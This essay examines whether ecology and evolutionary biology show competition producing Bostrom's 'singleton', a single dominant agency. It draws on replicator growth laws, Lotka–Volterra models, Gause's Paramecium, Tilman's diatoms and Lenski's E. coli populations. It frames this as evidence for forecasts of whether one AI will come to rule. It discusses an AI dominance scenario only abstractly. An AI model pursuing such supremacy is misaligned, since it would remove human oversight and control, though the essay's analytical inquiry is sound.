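# Whether biology and ecology show that competition produces a single dominant agent

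## What would a singleton look like in nature?

A singleton is a world order in which one decision-making agency stands above all others and nothing can displace it. The term comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who described it in *What is a Singleton?* (2005) as a tool for thinking about humanity's future. A world government or a sufficiently powerful machine might be one. Bostrom thinks intelligent life from Earth will probably end up forming a singleton, partly because human societies have organised themselves in ever larger units.

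Arguments about whether competition produces a singleton often rest on a general belief that rivals fight until one is left, or that they never do. Biology offers the longest record for checking such beliefs, because living things have competed on Earth for more than three billion years. *AI Monotheism vs AI Polytheism* (2026), an essay on whether one artificial intelligence will rule or many will persist, considers a related question as part of its forecast, which is why the world today holds so many agents of such different sizes and abilities. The biological record can help answer that question only if it is clear what would count as a singleton among organisms. When biologists call a species "dominant", they usually mean something much weaker.

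### Bostrom's definition

According to Bostrom, the agency at the top of a singleton can prevent any threat to its existence and supremacy, whether internal or external. It can also exert effective control over the major features of its domain, including taxation and the allocation of territory. He does not require it to be the largest or the most numerous.

A singleton could contain many different independent agents with their own goals, as a liberal democracy does, and those agents might even choose the singleton's goals. A superintelligent machine acting as a singleton could be almost invisible, enforcing only a few background conditions such as security. Bostrom's definition also allows a singleton to arise in several ways. One contender might defeat all the others, the world might become a democratic republic, or a moral code might spread because its followers favour one another until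 others no longer benefit from holding out.

Whether an ecosystem has a singleton depends on whether any agency stands above the others, so a count of species cannot settle the question by itself. A lake with four hundred species could in principle have a singleton if one agency set the terms for the rest, while a lake with a single species could have none if its members were separate competitors.

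### Why a species is not an agent

Species spread through natural selection, which no one needs to direct. *The Selfish Machine*, a paper in the philosophy of science, repeats the biologist Richard Lewontin's three conditions for natural selection: individuals differ, the differences affect their fitness, and offspring inherit them. Fitness here means the number of surviving offspring an individual can expect to leave, compared with others around it. Where the three conditions hold, traits that raise fitness become more common over the generations. *Intelligence or evolution*, a post on a forum for AI safety research, distinguishes intended outcomes from unintended ones. The success of a species is nearly always unintended.

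The members of a species are also one another's rivals. Darwin (1859), in *The Origin of Species*, held that the struggle for life is most severe between individuals and varieties of the same species, because they need the same food and the same places to live. He described Scotch firs on the heaths near Farnham, in the south of England. On open heath, cattle browsed the young firs so closely that he found thirty-two stunted trees in one square yard, one of which had failed to grow above the heather in twenty-six years. Where landowners had enclosed the heath, firs had sown themselves so thickly that they could not all live. The fences allowed the species to spread without any decision by the firs, even as each young fir seriously harmed its neighbours.

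Biologists talk about organisms as if they had aims, saying, for example, that the swallow flies south because it wants to escape the cold. Okasha (2022), in *Goal Attributions in Biology*, defends this way of talking when the organism has "unity of purpose", meaning that its various traits all evolved because they contributed to one overall goal, its fitness. That requires its genes to have the same evolutionary interests, and sometimes they don't. In the fruit fly *Drosophila pseudoobscura*, some males carry an X chromosome with genes that destroy all the sperm bearing a Y. This benefits the chromosome but leaves the male with far fewer viable sperm. Parasites can disrupt this unity too. An ant infected with a certain liver fluke climbs a blade of grass every evening and clamps itself to the tip, where a sheep is more likely to eat it. This helps the fluke, which needs to get into a sheep,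 but not the ant.

A single body can fall short of being one unified agent, and a species falls much further short, because what raises one member's fitness often lowers another's. In *Concepts of agency in biology* (2023), Okasha applies the phrase "as-if agency" mainly to individual organisms, sometimes to genes or groups, and not to the evolutionary process as a whole. Selfish interests usually divide the members of a group, so he accepts a group as an agent only if it resembles a superorganism, a colony whose members act so consistently for the whole that it behaves as one individual.

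In his review of Okasha's book *Agents and Goals in Evolution*, the philosopher Robert Wilson objects that this condition is unclear. Read literally, it would disqualify almost every organism, because some genetic conflict is very common. A looser reading no longer settles whether a given thing is an agent. Wilson concludes that unity comes in degrees. He seems to be right, so unity should work as a scale here, with a healthy animal body near the top and a species of fir near the bottom.

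Common descent can move a group up the scale. A clone is a set of cells or individuals descended from one ancestor by copying, without the gene mixing of sex. Relatedness measures how genetically similar two individuals are compared with the average of their population, and between members of a clone in a mixed population it is 1, the maximum. *Conflict and conflict resolution in the major transitions* (2023), a review of how independent units came to form larger ones, finds that the members' evolutionary interests coincide completely in a small clonal group of cells. That is why the cells of a body can cooperate as they do.

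*Contextual organismality* describes a stricter criterion biologists have, by which a group has become an organism when selection between groups is so strong that selection within them has stopped. This is close to Bostrom's idea of a singleton. He suggests that a singleton could deliberately change which traits selection favors in its population, and LessWrong's *Singleton*, an encyclopedia entry on the idea, gives holding Darwinian pressures in check as an example of what a singleton might do. So a singleton would be more than a very successful product of natural selection, because it could override selection within its domain.

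### Four tests and two measures

Ecologists' threshold for calling a species dominant is much lower than the threshold for a singleton. *Nighttime warming enhances drought resistance of plant communities in a temperate steppe* (2016) classes a plant species as dominant if it makes up more than 5% of total abundance. Of the 48 species on that steppe, five were dominant, eleven subordinate and 32 rare. *A field-measured dataset of plant and soil characteristics spanning six grassland types* (2026), a survey on the Tibetan Plateau, uses the same threshold. It is normal in ecology for five species to be dominant at once, whereas a domain can have only one singleton by definition.

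A species can also become common without outcompeting others, because its niche, the set of conditions and resources under which it can maintain itself, may cover a large area. *A Link between Species Abundance and Plant Strategies for Semi-Natural Dry Grasslands* distinguishes plants that become dominant by winning scarce resources from plants that suffer less from limits unrelated to competition. *Are dominant plant species more susceptible to leaf‐mining insects?* notes that ecologists also recognise keystone species, which have a large influence on their community despite being much less abundant than the dominant species.

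Since abundance, victory and influence can come apart like this, it is better to ask about them separately. Four tests, most of them drawn from Bostrom's definition, do the job:

- Share. How much of the available food, light, space or energy does the candidate take, or have at its disposal? Bostrom doesn't ask for this directly, but an agency that can tax and allot territory has the resources of its domain at its disposal even when it leaves them in other hands.
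- Exclusion. Can it keep rivals out, or keep them too weak to challenge it? Only rivals for the top position count. A singleton can tolerate any number of subordinates.
- Control. Does it determine what others do, beyond taking things they need? A tree that shades a seedling starves it without directing it. The fluke does direct its ant, though it has a negligible share of the meadow.
- Unity. Does it act as one? The EA Forum entry on the singleton hypothesis applies this to people: humanity would be a singleton only if it behaved roughly like a coherent agent.

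A singleton has to pass all four tests. A species needs only a modest share to count as dominant in ecology, but a dominant agent has to be unified before it makes sense to ask what it controls.

The first of two measures that go with the tests is the size of the arena, the bounded space and stock of resources within which the competition takes place, such as a lake, the planet, or one of the microscopic pits in the lining of the gut. Bostrom allows that several singletons could exist in the universe if they were too far apart to affect one another, but he would not count a government of the whole Earth while independent space colonies lay within reach. By that standard, hardly any biological arena is closed. Darwin reported that several of the most common plants on the plains of La Plata, in South America, had come from Europe, and that some covered square leagues almost to the exclusion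 of everything else. The plants that grew there before had been safe only while an ocean kept these competitors out. It still makes sense to look for a winner within a small arena, but a win there is weaker evidence that competition produces a single dominant agent.

The other measure is how long the dominance lasts. Bostrom thinks a future singleton might be stable for ever, if surveillance and similar technologies let it stop every internal challenge. No one can observe a living population for ever, so a practical measure counts the competitors' generations as well as years. A month is about 30 generations for cells that divide every day, but a tiny fraction of one generation for oaks.

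### A pond covered with algae

A warm spell and fertiliser from a nearby field can quickly turn a whole pond green. *Why winners sometimes take all, and sometimes don’t*, an essay on competition in the business newsletter Every, describes marine blooms of phytoplankton (microscopic drifting organisms that live by photosynthesis) that emerge within days and are visible from space.

The algae do very well on share, since they take most of the light that reaches the water. They do moderately well on exclusion, because they can shade out plants rooted on the bottom but can't stop another kind of alga from drifting in or keep out the small animals that graze on them.

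A bloom does not control the rest of the pond, though it may seem to because it affects everything there. It changes the light and the oxygen, and fish may die as a result. Okasha recounts that the philosopher Ernest Nagel recognised a process as goal-directed if it can reach its end by different routes and keeps to that end when disturbed. The human body regulates the water in its blood this way, correcting for both too much and too little. Nothing in the bloom corrects for what the fish do. If the fish behaved differently, the algae would go on growing exactly as before.

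The algae also lack unity. A bloom may contain several species, which compete with each other. Even if every cell belonged to one clone and so had the same evolutionary interests, each would still absorb light and divide independently. Shared interests make joint action possible, but it also requires coordination, which the cells in a bloom lack.

The algae dominate only one pond, perhaps for a few weeks, before nutrients run out or the weather changes. Crowding can also bring disease. Darwin observed that when game animals multiply excessively in a small tract, epidemics often follow, some of them apparently caused by parasitic worms that spread easily among crowded animals. An agency with Bostrom's first power would prevent such a threat, but the algae can't, and their own abundance may help cause it.

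### Two readings of nature

People draw opposite lessons about singletons from nature. One is that competition tends towards a single winner. The argument starts with a calculation Darwin took from Linnaeus, that if an annual plant left only two seeds, and each seedling did the same, there would be a million plants after twenty years. No country could support all the offspring that every species can produce, so most must fail, and a type with a slight advantage benefits from it in every generation. Darwin saw this kind of competition on a three-by-four-foot plot of long-mown turf. Once the plants could grow freely, the vigorous ones crowded out the weak, and nine of the twenty species died.

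The other lesson is that competition tends towards lasting plurality. Its supporters can cite the same plot, where eleven species were still growing. Darwin described both tendencies in the introduction to *The Origin of Species*, where he wrote that natural selection causes much extinction and also leads to what he called divergence of character, in which the descendants of a common stock grow less alike. Divergence reduces competition because organisms that live in different ways need fewer of the same resources.

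*Surprised by Brains* (2008), by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, presents the dispute as a dialogue between two imaginary observers of the first humans. The Believer says that hominids alone will "carry the burden of destiny". The Skeptic answers that they would die within a week without plants to eat, and that no species ever carries that burden by itself. Yudkowsky wrote the piece to show how absurd the rise of intelligence would have sounded in advance, and the Believer turned out to be mostly right. The Skeptic is right that humans need plants, but this is a weak argument against a singleton, because a dominant agent can still depend on others, as a ruler depends on farmers.

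The two readings differ in how they explain the eleven survivors. The contest may be unfinished, in which case the number of survivors should keep falling if the turf is left alone for long enough. Or the plot may have reached a lasting state, and the number should level off. Both readings could also be true at different scales, with many niches and one winner in each. The questions would then be how wide a niche can get and whether a winner can expand beyond its own.

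If one species of grass took over the whole plot of turf, it would still fall well short of a singleton, because its individual plants would compete with each other for light. Units that stop competing and merge, as the ancestors of the cells in an animal's body once did, may come closer to a singleton than a species that eliminates its rivals.

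## When does competition leave a single winner?

Darwin's plot of turf still held eleven species when he counted them. Whether one would eventually have displaced the rest depends largely on how each plant's growth changes as it becomes more common. An early lead tends to become permanent if a plant multiplies faster as it spreads, but rarer plants can catch up if it multiplies more slowly. Theorists worked out much of the mathematics for replicators, molecules that copy themselves, to understand how evolution started before there were cells, but the same equations apply to anything that multiplies.

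### Three growth laws

The growth law of a population is dx/dt = kx^p, where x is the population's size, dx/dt is its growth rate, and k is a constant for how well its members multiply. Dividing by x gives the growth per member, kx^(p−1). If p is 1, each member multiplies at the same rate k whatever the population's size, so growth is exponential. If p is below 1, growth per member falls as the population gets larger, and if p is above 1, it rises.

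Nothing in this law makes populations compete, since each could grow without affecting the others. The theory therefore adds a shared limit, usually a flow reactor, which is a tank that takes in food and overflows at a rate that keeps the total amount of replicators constant. Kamimura and Kaneko (2017), in *Exponential growth for self-reproduction in a catalytic reaction network*, give equations for two types that come to this:

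dx₁/dt = k₁x₁^p − x₁φ

dx₂/dt = k₂x₂^p − x₂φ

The sizes x₁ and x₂ are now shares that add up to 1, and φ, the outflow, equals the combined production k₁x₁^p + k₂x₂^p. The overflow removes the same fraction of each type, so it can't change the ratio between them. Only growth per member can do that, and the ratio stands still when k₁x₁^(p−1) equals k₂x₂^(p−1), or in other words when

x₁/x₂ = (k₁/k₂)^(1/(1−p)).

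When p is below 1, the mixture always moves towards this ratio, so the better replicator gets a larger share but never the whole tank. Suppose p = 1/2 and type 1 has twice the k of type 2. The formula gives 2², so the mixture settles at 4:1, with type 1 making up 80% of the tank. If type 1 reached 90%, its members would multiply at a rate of about 2.1 and those of type 2 at about 3.2, so type 2 would recover. Varga and Szathmáry (1997), in *An extremum principle for parabolic competition*, proved that any number of types will coexist this way, reaching the same equilibrium from every starting mixture.

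When p is exactly 1, no such balance exists unless the two rates are equal. The ratio between the types grows as e^((k₁−k₂)t), so the faster type always wins, even if its advantage is small. A difference of 0.01 per generation, or about 1%, doubles the ratio in about 69 generations. A type with that advantage would grow from one in a million to 99% of the population in about 1,840 generations, which is five years for cells that divide every day.

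When p is above 1, the balance ratio becomes a tipping point, and whichever type is past it pulls further ahead. The reason is easiest to see when the populations can grow without a limit. For p = 2 the solution is x(t) = x₀/(1 − x₀kt), where x₀ is the starting size, and it goes to infinity at the finite time 1/(x₀k). Suppose two populations both have k = 0.01 and start at 1.0 and 0.9. The leader diverges at t = 100, when the follower has reached only 9. A newcomer with five times the k but a tenth of the leader's starting size has grown only from 0.1 to 0.2 by then, because the population with the larger x₀k diverges first and the newcomer's x₀k is half the leader's.

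A real population runs out of food before it can become infinite, but by then the leader makes up nearly all of it. The flow reactor gives the same winners, and the newcomer there would need to start with at least a fifth of the leader's numbers to overtake it. A new type normally starts as a single mutant, so in a large population it has practically no chance. *Evolutionary Game-Theoretic Approach to the Population Dynamics of Early Replicators* calls such outcomes "once-forever" decisions because a more efficient type can no longer replace the established one.

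The German chemist Manfred Eigen introduced the constant-total constraint in 1971, and Kamimura and Kaneko credit him and Peter Schuster with the arguments about selection under the different growth laws. The Hungarian biologist Eörs Szathmáry worked out the case of p below 1 with I. Gladkih in 1989 and discussed the growth laws together in *Simple growth laws and selection consequences* (1991). Researchers now call the three outcomes survival of everybody, survival of the fittest and survival of the common (sometimes survival of the first).

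A singleton has to exclude rivals, and only the last of these cases, with p above 1, gives an incumbent any security against them. Under exponential growth, the winner takes over the whole tank but loses it as soon as a slightly faster type appears. With p above 1, the incumbent is good at excluding rivals even though it takes no action against them.

### Which law do real populations follow?

Some molecules made in the laboratory grow with p = 1/2. In 1986 Günter von Kiedrowski made a short strand of six DNA-like units that copies itself by lining up two three-unit pieces and helping them join. *Adaptive Dynamics of Parabolic Replicators* (Meszéna and Szathmáry, 2001) explains that the new copy sticks to its template, and neither can be copied again until they separate. As the number of strands rises, a larger share of them is paired up and inactive, so the growth rate becomes proportional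 to the square root of the concentration. *Parabolic replicator dynamics and the principle of minimum Tsallis information gain* (Karev and Koonin, 2013) reports that almost all the artificial replicators that chemists have studied grow this way.

Replicating molecules can multiply exponentially only if each new strand separates from the strand it was copied from. *Early Replicons* (Schuster and Stadler, 2007) gives the example of RNA from simple viruses that infect bacteria, where a single enzyme copies the strand and keeps the copy separate from the original as it works. Bacteria with plenty of food also grow exponentially, because each cell can divide without help from the others.

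Growth becomes hyperbolic, with p above 1, when replication takes more than one individual. *What it takes to solve the Origin(s) of Life* (2023) gives sexual reproduction and other kinds of mutual help as examples. If finding a partner limits reproduction, doubling the population doubles each member's chance of meeting one. Karev and Koonin also class world population growth as hyperbolic, though it has slowed since the 1960s. Some forecasters expect economies with advanced AI to grow hyperbolically. *The monetary growth order*, a paper that compares money with replicators, mentions the origin of the genetic code as a case where hyperbolic growth may have permanently fixed one version. That would help explain why nearly all life uses the same code, but no one observed the competition, and a single code could have other causes.

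The best-studied hyperbolic system is theoretical. In *The Hypercycle*, Eigen and Schuster (1978) analysed rings of replicators in which each type helps the next multiply, and the last helps the first. They proposed that these rings let several molecules preserve more information together than any could alone. The members of a ring cooperate, but separate rings compete, and Hofbauer later proved Eigen and Schuster's conjecture that rings with no members in common exclude one another. *Mathematical Models of Evolution and Replicator Systems Dynamics* (2026) adds that one ring can still replace another if they share some members.

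A winning hypercycle is also vulnerable to parasites. In a ring of three types, a fourth type can take the help meant for the third while helping no one. If the parasite makes better use of that help, the third type disappears, and the ring collapses because it can't function with a gap. Size protects the ring against a separate rival but not against a parasite that lives off its own members. Bostrom's singleton can prevent internal threats as well as external ones, so a hypercycle wouldn't meet his definition even if it permanently defeated outside rivals.

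The exponent isn't a fixed property of a replicator, either. Kamimura and Kaneko simulated two kinds of molecule that each helped the other to replicate, on a grid where each site could hold only one molecule. When replication was slow, the molecules mixed well and growth was hyperbolic, as the simple theory predicts. When replication was fast, they formed a dense cluster that could grow only at its edge, so the number of molecules rose roughly as the square of time on a flat grid and as the cube in three dimensions, which is growth with p below 1. Growth was exponential when one kind of molecule replicated and decayed much more slowly than the other.

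"Survival of everybody" is also partly an artefact of the formula. When p is below 1, growth per member goes to infinity as a population shrinks to nothing, so no type can die out. Kovács, Barabás and colleagues (2026), in *The ecology and evolution of sub-exponential replicators*, replaced the formula with a model of strands pairing and separating. In this model, rare strands seldom meet their own kind, so a rare type grows exponentially at a finite rate, which may be too low for it to survive. Only a limited number of types can coexist. At most one of them can be an exponential grower, and that type absorbs any increase in the total concentration, even when it copies itself more slowly than the others.

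Coexistence also requires strands to inhibit mainly their own type. Meszéna and Szathmáry found that if strands of different types pair as readily as identical ones, crowding slows every type equally and the faster replicator wins. In *Stochastic parabolic growth promotes coexistence and a relaxed error threshold*, Paczkó, Szathmáry and Szilágyi (2024) simulated ten types of short RNA-like strand and found that cutting the inflow of building blocks could also switch the outcome from coexistence to survival of the fittest. Parabolic growth therefore protects diversity only under certain conditions, and Kovács and colleagues note that the evidence for it in populations of living species is controversial.

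### Crowding your own kind or crowding others

Ecologists usually start from a different pair of equations, which the mathematicians Alfred Lotka and Vito Volterra developed independently in the 1920s and 1930s. They build on the logistic curve, in which a population grows quickly at first and levels off at a carrying capacity K, the largest number its surroundings can support. For two competing species,

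dN₁/dt = r₁N₁(K₁ − N₁ − α₁₂N₂)/K₁

dN₂/dt = r₂N₂(K₂ − N₂ − α₂₁N₁)/K₂.

N is the number of individuals in a species, and r is the species' per-capita growth rate when it is rare. The coefficient α₁₂ measures how much one individual of species 2 reduces the per-capita growth rate of species 1, relative to the effect of one more individual of species 1. If α₁₂ is 0.5, adding two individuals of species 2 has the same effect as adding one of species 1.

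The outcome depends on whether a few individuals of each species could increase in a habitat already filled by the other. Species 1 could increase if the room left for it, K₁ − α₁₂K₂, is above zero. In these three examples, both carrying capacities (K₁ and K₂) are 100 and the growth rates are equal.

| α₁₂ | α₂₁ | Room for a few of species 1 | Room for a few of species 2 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
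| 0.5 | 1.5 | 50 | −50 | Species 1 always wins |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 50 | 50 | Both persist, at about 67 each |
| 1.5 | 1.5 | −50 | −50 | Whichever starts ahead wins |

When both coefficients are 1.5, a starting advantage of 11 individuals to 10 decides which competitor wins. Even a single pair could establish itself among a hundred competitors if both were 0.5, at least if chance didn't wipe the pair out first.

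Species coexist when each one limits itself more than it limits the other, just as parabolic replicators coexist when strands mostly inhibit their own kind. Meszéna and Szathmáry showed that at low concentrations and with a constant food supply, their equations for paired strands become the Lotka–Volterra equations. One difference is that a species' intrinsic growth rate, r, has no effect on whether it can invade. A species that multiplies slowly can displace one that multiplies quickly if it takes up more of the other's room. The biologist James Mallet notes that Darwin's "struggle for existence" covered both natural selection and ecological competition, which textbooks now mostly treat separately.

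The Russian biologist Georgy Gause tested this theory with *Paramecium*, a single-celled organism that lives in ponds, and reported the results in *The Struggle for Existence* (1934). He kept the organisms in small tubes, gave them a regular ration of bacteria and counted them as the cultures grew. In separate tubes, *P. aurelia* and *P. caudatum* both increased and then levelled off, roughly following the logistic curve. When he put them together, both increased at first, but *P. caudatum* then declined towards extinction over the following weeks while *P. aurelia* continued to thrive.

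Gause got a different result when he paired *P. caudatum* with *P. bursaria*. Both species survived together because *P. caudatum* fed mainly on bacteria suspended in the upper part of the tube, while *P. bursaria* fed mainly on yeast that had settled at the bottom. Even an environment as simple as a tube could contain two niches.

His experiments led to the principle of competitive exclusion, which holds that two populations cannot coexist indefinitely in a constant environment if the same single factor limits them both. This principle is much narrower than the claim that competition leaves one winner. It allows coexistence when there is a second limiting factor or the environment keeps changing, and it sets no limit on how long the loser takes to disappear.

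### The winner leaves the least food

An ecologist normally has to grow two species together to measure the competition coefficients in the Lotka–Volterra equations, and by then the experiment has already shown which species wins. The ecologist David Tilman found a way to predict the winner from measurements of each species on its own.

A population consumes food until its growth only just replaces its losses. In Schuster and Stadler's equations for a single replicator in a flow reactor, each molecule multiplies at a rate kR, where R is the concentration of food, and the population loses members to decay at rate d and to outflow at rate r. The population stops growing when kR = d + r, which leaves food at (d + r)/k, a level Tilman called R*. A competitor with a lower R* can still grow at that level, and as it grows it reduces the food to its own R*. The original population can then no longer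 replace its losses and dies out. The species with the lowest R* for the limiting resource therefore wins, whatever the starting numbers.

The species that grows fastest when food is plentiful does not always win. In most living things, growth levels off as food increases. A standard formula for the growth rate is gR/(R + h), where R is the food level, g is the maximum rate, and h is the food level that allows half of it. Suppose species A has g = 1.0 per day and h = 4, species B has g = 0.6 per day and h = 1, and both lose a quarter of their members per day. With food at 10, A grows at 0.71 per day before losses and B at only 0.55, so A takes an early lead. But A needs a food level of at least 1.33 to replace its losses, while B needs only 0.71. Once the two species have eaten the food down below 1.33, A shrinks while B keeps growing, and B eventually takes over completely.

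Tilman tested the rule on diatoms, single-celled algae that need silicate to build their glassy shells. In an experiment published in 1981, he, Mark Mattson and Sara Langer grew *Asterionella formosa* and *Synedra ulna* separately at several temperatures, with silicate as the limiting nutrient, and measured how far each species reduced it. *Synedra* left less silicate behind in warm water, and *Asterionella* left less in cooler water. When they grew the two together, *Synedra* displaced *Asterionella* in the warm cultures and lost in the cooler ones, as expected from the separate measurements. A change of several degrees reversed the result, so neither species was the better competitor at every temperature.

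In earlier experiments, published in 1977, Tilman varied the ratio of phosphate to silicate in cultures of *Asterionella* and another diatom, *Cyclotella meneghiniana*. *Asterionella* could survive on less phosphate than *Cyclotella* but needed more silicate. *Asterionella* won where phosphate limited both species, and *Cyclotella* won where silicate did. At intermediate ratios, a different nutrient limited each species, and they coexisted.

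These results are strong evidence for the rule because Tilman made the predictions from cultures in which each species grew alone. They also suggest that, in a steady environment, the surviving species cannot outnumber the limiting resources. *Ecology and Evolution in the RNA World* applies this limit to early replicators, which would have needed four kinds of nucleotide. If they competed only for those nucleotides, at most four complementary pairs of strands could coexist. Most ecosystems hold far more species than this limit would suggest, so other factors must help species coexist.

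### Winning by chance

In all these models the populations are so large that luck makes no difference. In a finite population, one lineage can replace all the others without being better at anything. This happens through genetic drift, the change in the shares of different types because some individuals happen to leave more descendants than others.

The Moran process is a simple model of how one lineage can take over a population. It starts with N identical cells, each labelled with its own colour, which its descendants inherit. At every step, one randomly chosen cell divides, and the new cell replaces another cell chosen at random. The number of cells of each colour rises and falls, but a colour that disappears cannot come back, so eventually only one is left. Geneticists say that this colour has reached fixation.

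Each of the N starting cells has a 1/N chance of founding the winning lineage, so a colour that makes up 30% of the population has a 30% chance of winning. Drift takes roughly N generations on average to leave a single lineage, if a generation is N replacements. That is about three months for a hundred cells that divide daily, but more than two million years for a billion.

Drift also makes selection less reliable. A single mutant with a 1% advantage in a population of a hundred has only about a 1.6% chance of taking over, compared with 1% for a mutant with no advantage. In a very large population, its chance is still only about 1%, because drift will probably eliminate it while it is rare. If it survives that stage, the deterministic equations describe its spread well, and it will almost certainly take over.

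Where rare types have an advantage, they can persist despite drift for a very long time. In part of their study, Paczkó and colleagues used a Moran process to model parabolic replicators in populations of 1,000 to 100,000 molecules. Most of the types coexisted stably when the population was large and the types copied themselves at similar rates. In smaller populations, random losses could eliminate types that would survive under the equations for infinite populations.

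Finding that only one lineage remains is therefore weak evidence that it was superior. Given enough generations, drift alone would leave every cell in a small patch of tissue descended from one ancestor. New mutations will also have arisen among that ancestor's descendants, so they may differ from one another and continue to compete.

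## Why do most ecosystems keep many competitors?

Under Tilman's rule, a steady, uniform environment can't support more species than there are resources limiting them. A lake should therefore support very few species of algae, because most algae need light, carbon dioxide and the same handful of dissolved nutrients. Yet a lake often contains dozens of species.

### Too many species for one lake

In *The Paradox of the Plankton* (1961), the ecologist G. Evelyn Hutchinson famously asked why many species of algae coexist in the same water. The theory of competitive exclusion predicts that one species should eventually displace all the others. Turbulence carries the cells up and down through the surface water, so they have little chance to specialise in a particular depth. Their coexistence is most puzzling in summer, when nutrients are so scarce that competition is probably severe.

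Hutchinson thought the theory was sound because it follows mathematically from its assumptions, so he looked for an assumption that lakes violate. He suspected it was the assumption of constant conditions. Laboratory animals can finish competing before their environment changes. Birds and mammals compete over many years, so each species has to cope with the full range of seasons. Algae reproduce over days or weeks, so their competition takes an intermediate amount of time. By the time one species has nearly displaced another, a change of season may have removed its advantage.

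Changing conditions alone can't explain why competitors coexist, because species that depend on favorable weather should sometimes die out through bad luck. Hutchinson noted that the same diatoms occur together over centuries or millennia in the sediments of Linsley Pond, Connecticut. Changing conditions can preserve a species for that long only if they tend to help it when it is rare.

Differences between places can also let competing species coexist. Tilman extended his theory of competition for nutrients and found that an unlimited number of species could coexist if the relative supply of two or more resources varied across a habitat, because each species would have places where the mixture suited it best. Competition can also create disturbances itself. In some models, the populations of several species sharing several nutrients fluctuate chaotically even in a constant environment, and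 long-running laboratory cultures of plankton support this idea.

### How a rare species recovers

All these explanations need to show why a species that becomes rare doesn't keep declining. Peter Chesson's *Mechanisms of maintenance of species diversity* measures stable coexistence by how fast each species recovers from low numbers. This recovery requires each species to limit itself more than it limits the others, as in the Lotka–Volterra equations.

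Whether two species meet this condition depends on how different their niches are and how unequal they are as competitors. The equations' two conditions for invasion, K₁ > α₁₂K₂ and K₂ > α₂₁K₁, can be rewritten as

ρ < f < 1/ρ,

where ρ = √(α₁₂α₂₁) is the overlap between the niches and f = (K₁/K₂)√(α₂₁/α₁₂) is the fitness of species 1 relative to species 2.

If both competition coefficients are 0.5, ρ is also 0.5, and the species coexist as long as neither is more than twice as fit as the other. If both are 0.9, a fitness advantage of 12% is enough to exclude the weaker species. If ρ is 1, the niches overlap completely and any advantage is enough.

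Chesson calls a process stabilising if it makes each species limit itself more, relative to how much it limits the others, and equalising if it reduces the difference in their average fitness. An equalising process can slow exclusion, but it can't help a rare species recover without some stabilisation. The two kinds of process are hard to separate in practice. The same two competition coefficients appear in ρ and f, so a change in what a species eats will usually affect both its niche and its fitness.

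Stabilisation produces negative frequency dependence, meaning that a type does worse as it becomes more common. A competitor trying to take over therefore finds each gain harder than the last. The growth law with p above 1 has the opposite effect, making a population harder to displace as it grows.

### Living on a winner's waste

In 1988, the biologist Richard Lenski set up twelve identical populations of the gut bacterium *Escherichia coli* to study evolution with as little ecology as possible. Each population lives in a flask with a little glucose. Every day, the researchers move 1% of the cells to fresh medium, where they multiply a hundredfold over about 6.6 generations. The researchers freeze samples every 500 generations.

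Good, McDonald and colleagues (2017), in *The Dynamics of Molecular Evolution Over 60,000 Generations*, sequenced the DNA in those samples. Many mutations became fairly common and then stopped spreading, without dying out. If the fittest type always took over, each successful mutation would have spread through the whole population. Mutations in the same genome become more or less common together, so the researchers could work out which mutations belonged to the same lineage.

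They found long-lasting coexistence in most of the populations. According to Markov (2017), in *Evolution in an unchanging environment*, at least nine of the twelve had two or more lineages that had coexisted for over 10,000 generations. A later analysis, *Correlated Allele Frequency Changes Reveal Clonal Structure and Selection*, is more cautious. It reports coexistence of that length in "some populations" and uses the figure of nine for those with prominent competition between clones.

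Biologists understand the mechanism best in one population, which contains a type that forms large colonies, called L, and a type that forms small ones, called S. L grows about 20% faster on glucose but excretes acetate, which is also food. After the glucose runs out, S switches to acetate sooner and eats much of it before L can start. S therefore has plenty of food when L is common, but as L becomes rare, acetate becomes scarce and L's faster growth on glucose lets it recover.

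*Coexisting ecotypes in long-term evolution emerged from interacting trade-offs* (Mukherjee, Ealy and colleagues, 2023) explains why one strain doesn't evolve to grow well on both glucose and acetate. A cell grows fastest on glucose by fermenting it, which requires less protein per unit of energy but releases acetate. Fast growth on glucose also slows the later switch to acetate, because the cell has to run part of its metabolism in reverse. The acetate that L releases therefore creates a niche that L can't fill itself.

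Mukherjee and colleagues tested this by mixing L and S at ratios of 10:1, 1:1 and 1:10. All the cultures reached a stable balance within days. Adding a large amount of acetate to the medium eliminated L, because S no longer needed L to produce it. Replacing glucose with glycerol, on which the cells excrete no acetate, also eliminated L. These results are strong evidence for the mechanism because the researchers could predict both eliminations from it.

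The pair also seems to be more than a historical accident. *Evolution and stability of complex microbial communities driven by trade-offs* (Huang, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2024) reviews experiments in which another laboratory removed one of the two types. The remaining type split again, and the new type had many of the traits of the missing one. *Can You Sequence Ecology?* describes separate experiments in which ten *E. coli* populations grew in a medium containing both glucose and acetate. All ten split into a similar pair, and each type could invade the other when rare.

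However, the by-product supported only two strains in Mukherjee and colleagues' simulations, where adding a third always eliminated one of the three. Coexistence between two types can also end. In another of Lenski's populations, two lineages coexisted for about 6,000 generations before one died out (Maddamsetti, Lenski and Barrick, 2015, *Adaptation, Clonal Interference, and Frequency-Dependent Interactions in a Long-Term Evolution Experiment*). *Phenotypic and molecular evolution across 10,000 generations in laboratory budding yeast populations* questions whether stable coexistence is as general as the *E. coli* results suggest.

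Lenski's populations support both readings of nature that Darwin's plot of turf left open. The lineages don't displace each other, but within each lineage's niche, new mutations keep arising and taking over. The number of niches also increased, though no one added a new food.

Something similar probably happens in lakes. Hutchinson pointed out that some algae need vitamins that others release. An efficient species that needs a vitamin would lose its supply if it eliminated the less efficient species that makes it.

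### Rock, paper, scissors

Competition can also be circular, so that A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. This happens in *E. coli* when some strains make a toxin called colicin. The toxin-producing cells kill sensitive cells. Resistant cells outgrow the producers because carrying the toxin genes slows the producers' growth. Sensitive cells outgrow the resistant ones because the mutations that keep the toxin out also interfere with taking in food.

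In 2002, researchers at Stanford and Yale published an experiment with three such strains. They first grew the strains in pairs to check that each one beat one of the others and lost to the other. Over a day in liquid, the resistant strain went through 1.9 times as many doublings as the producer but only 0.6 times as many as the sensitive strain.

The researchers then put all three strains together in different environments. On some plates, the bacteria grew in patches. Each day, the researchers transferred them by pressing the plate onto velvet and then pressing a fresh plate onto the same velvet, which preserved the pattern. All three strains remained abundant throughout the experiment. Photographs showed the producer spreading into the sensitive strain's patches while the resistant strain spread into the producer's.

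In shaken flasks, only the resistant strain remained at detectable levels by the end. Shaking brought the toxin into contact with sensitive cells everywhere, so the producer killed off the sensitive strain, the only competitor that could beat the resistant one. The resistant strain won even though it neither made the toxin nor grew fastest on its own.

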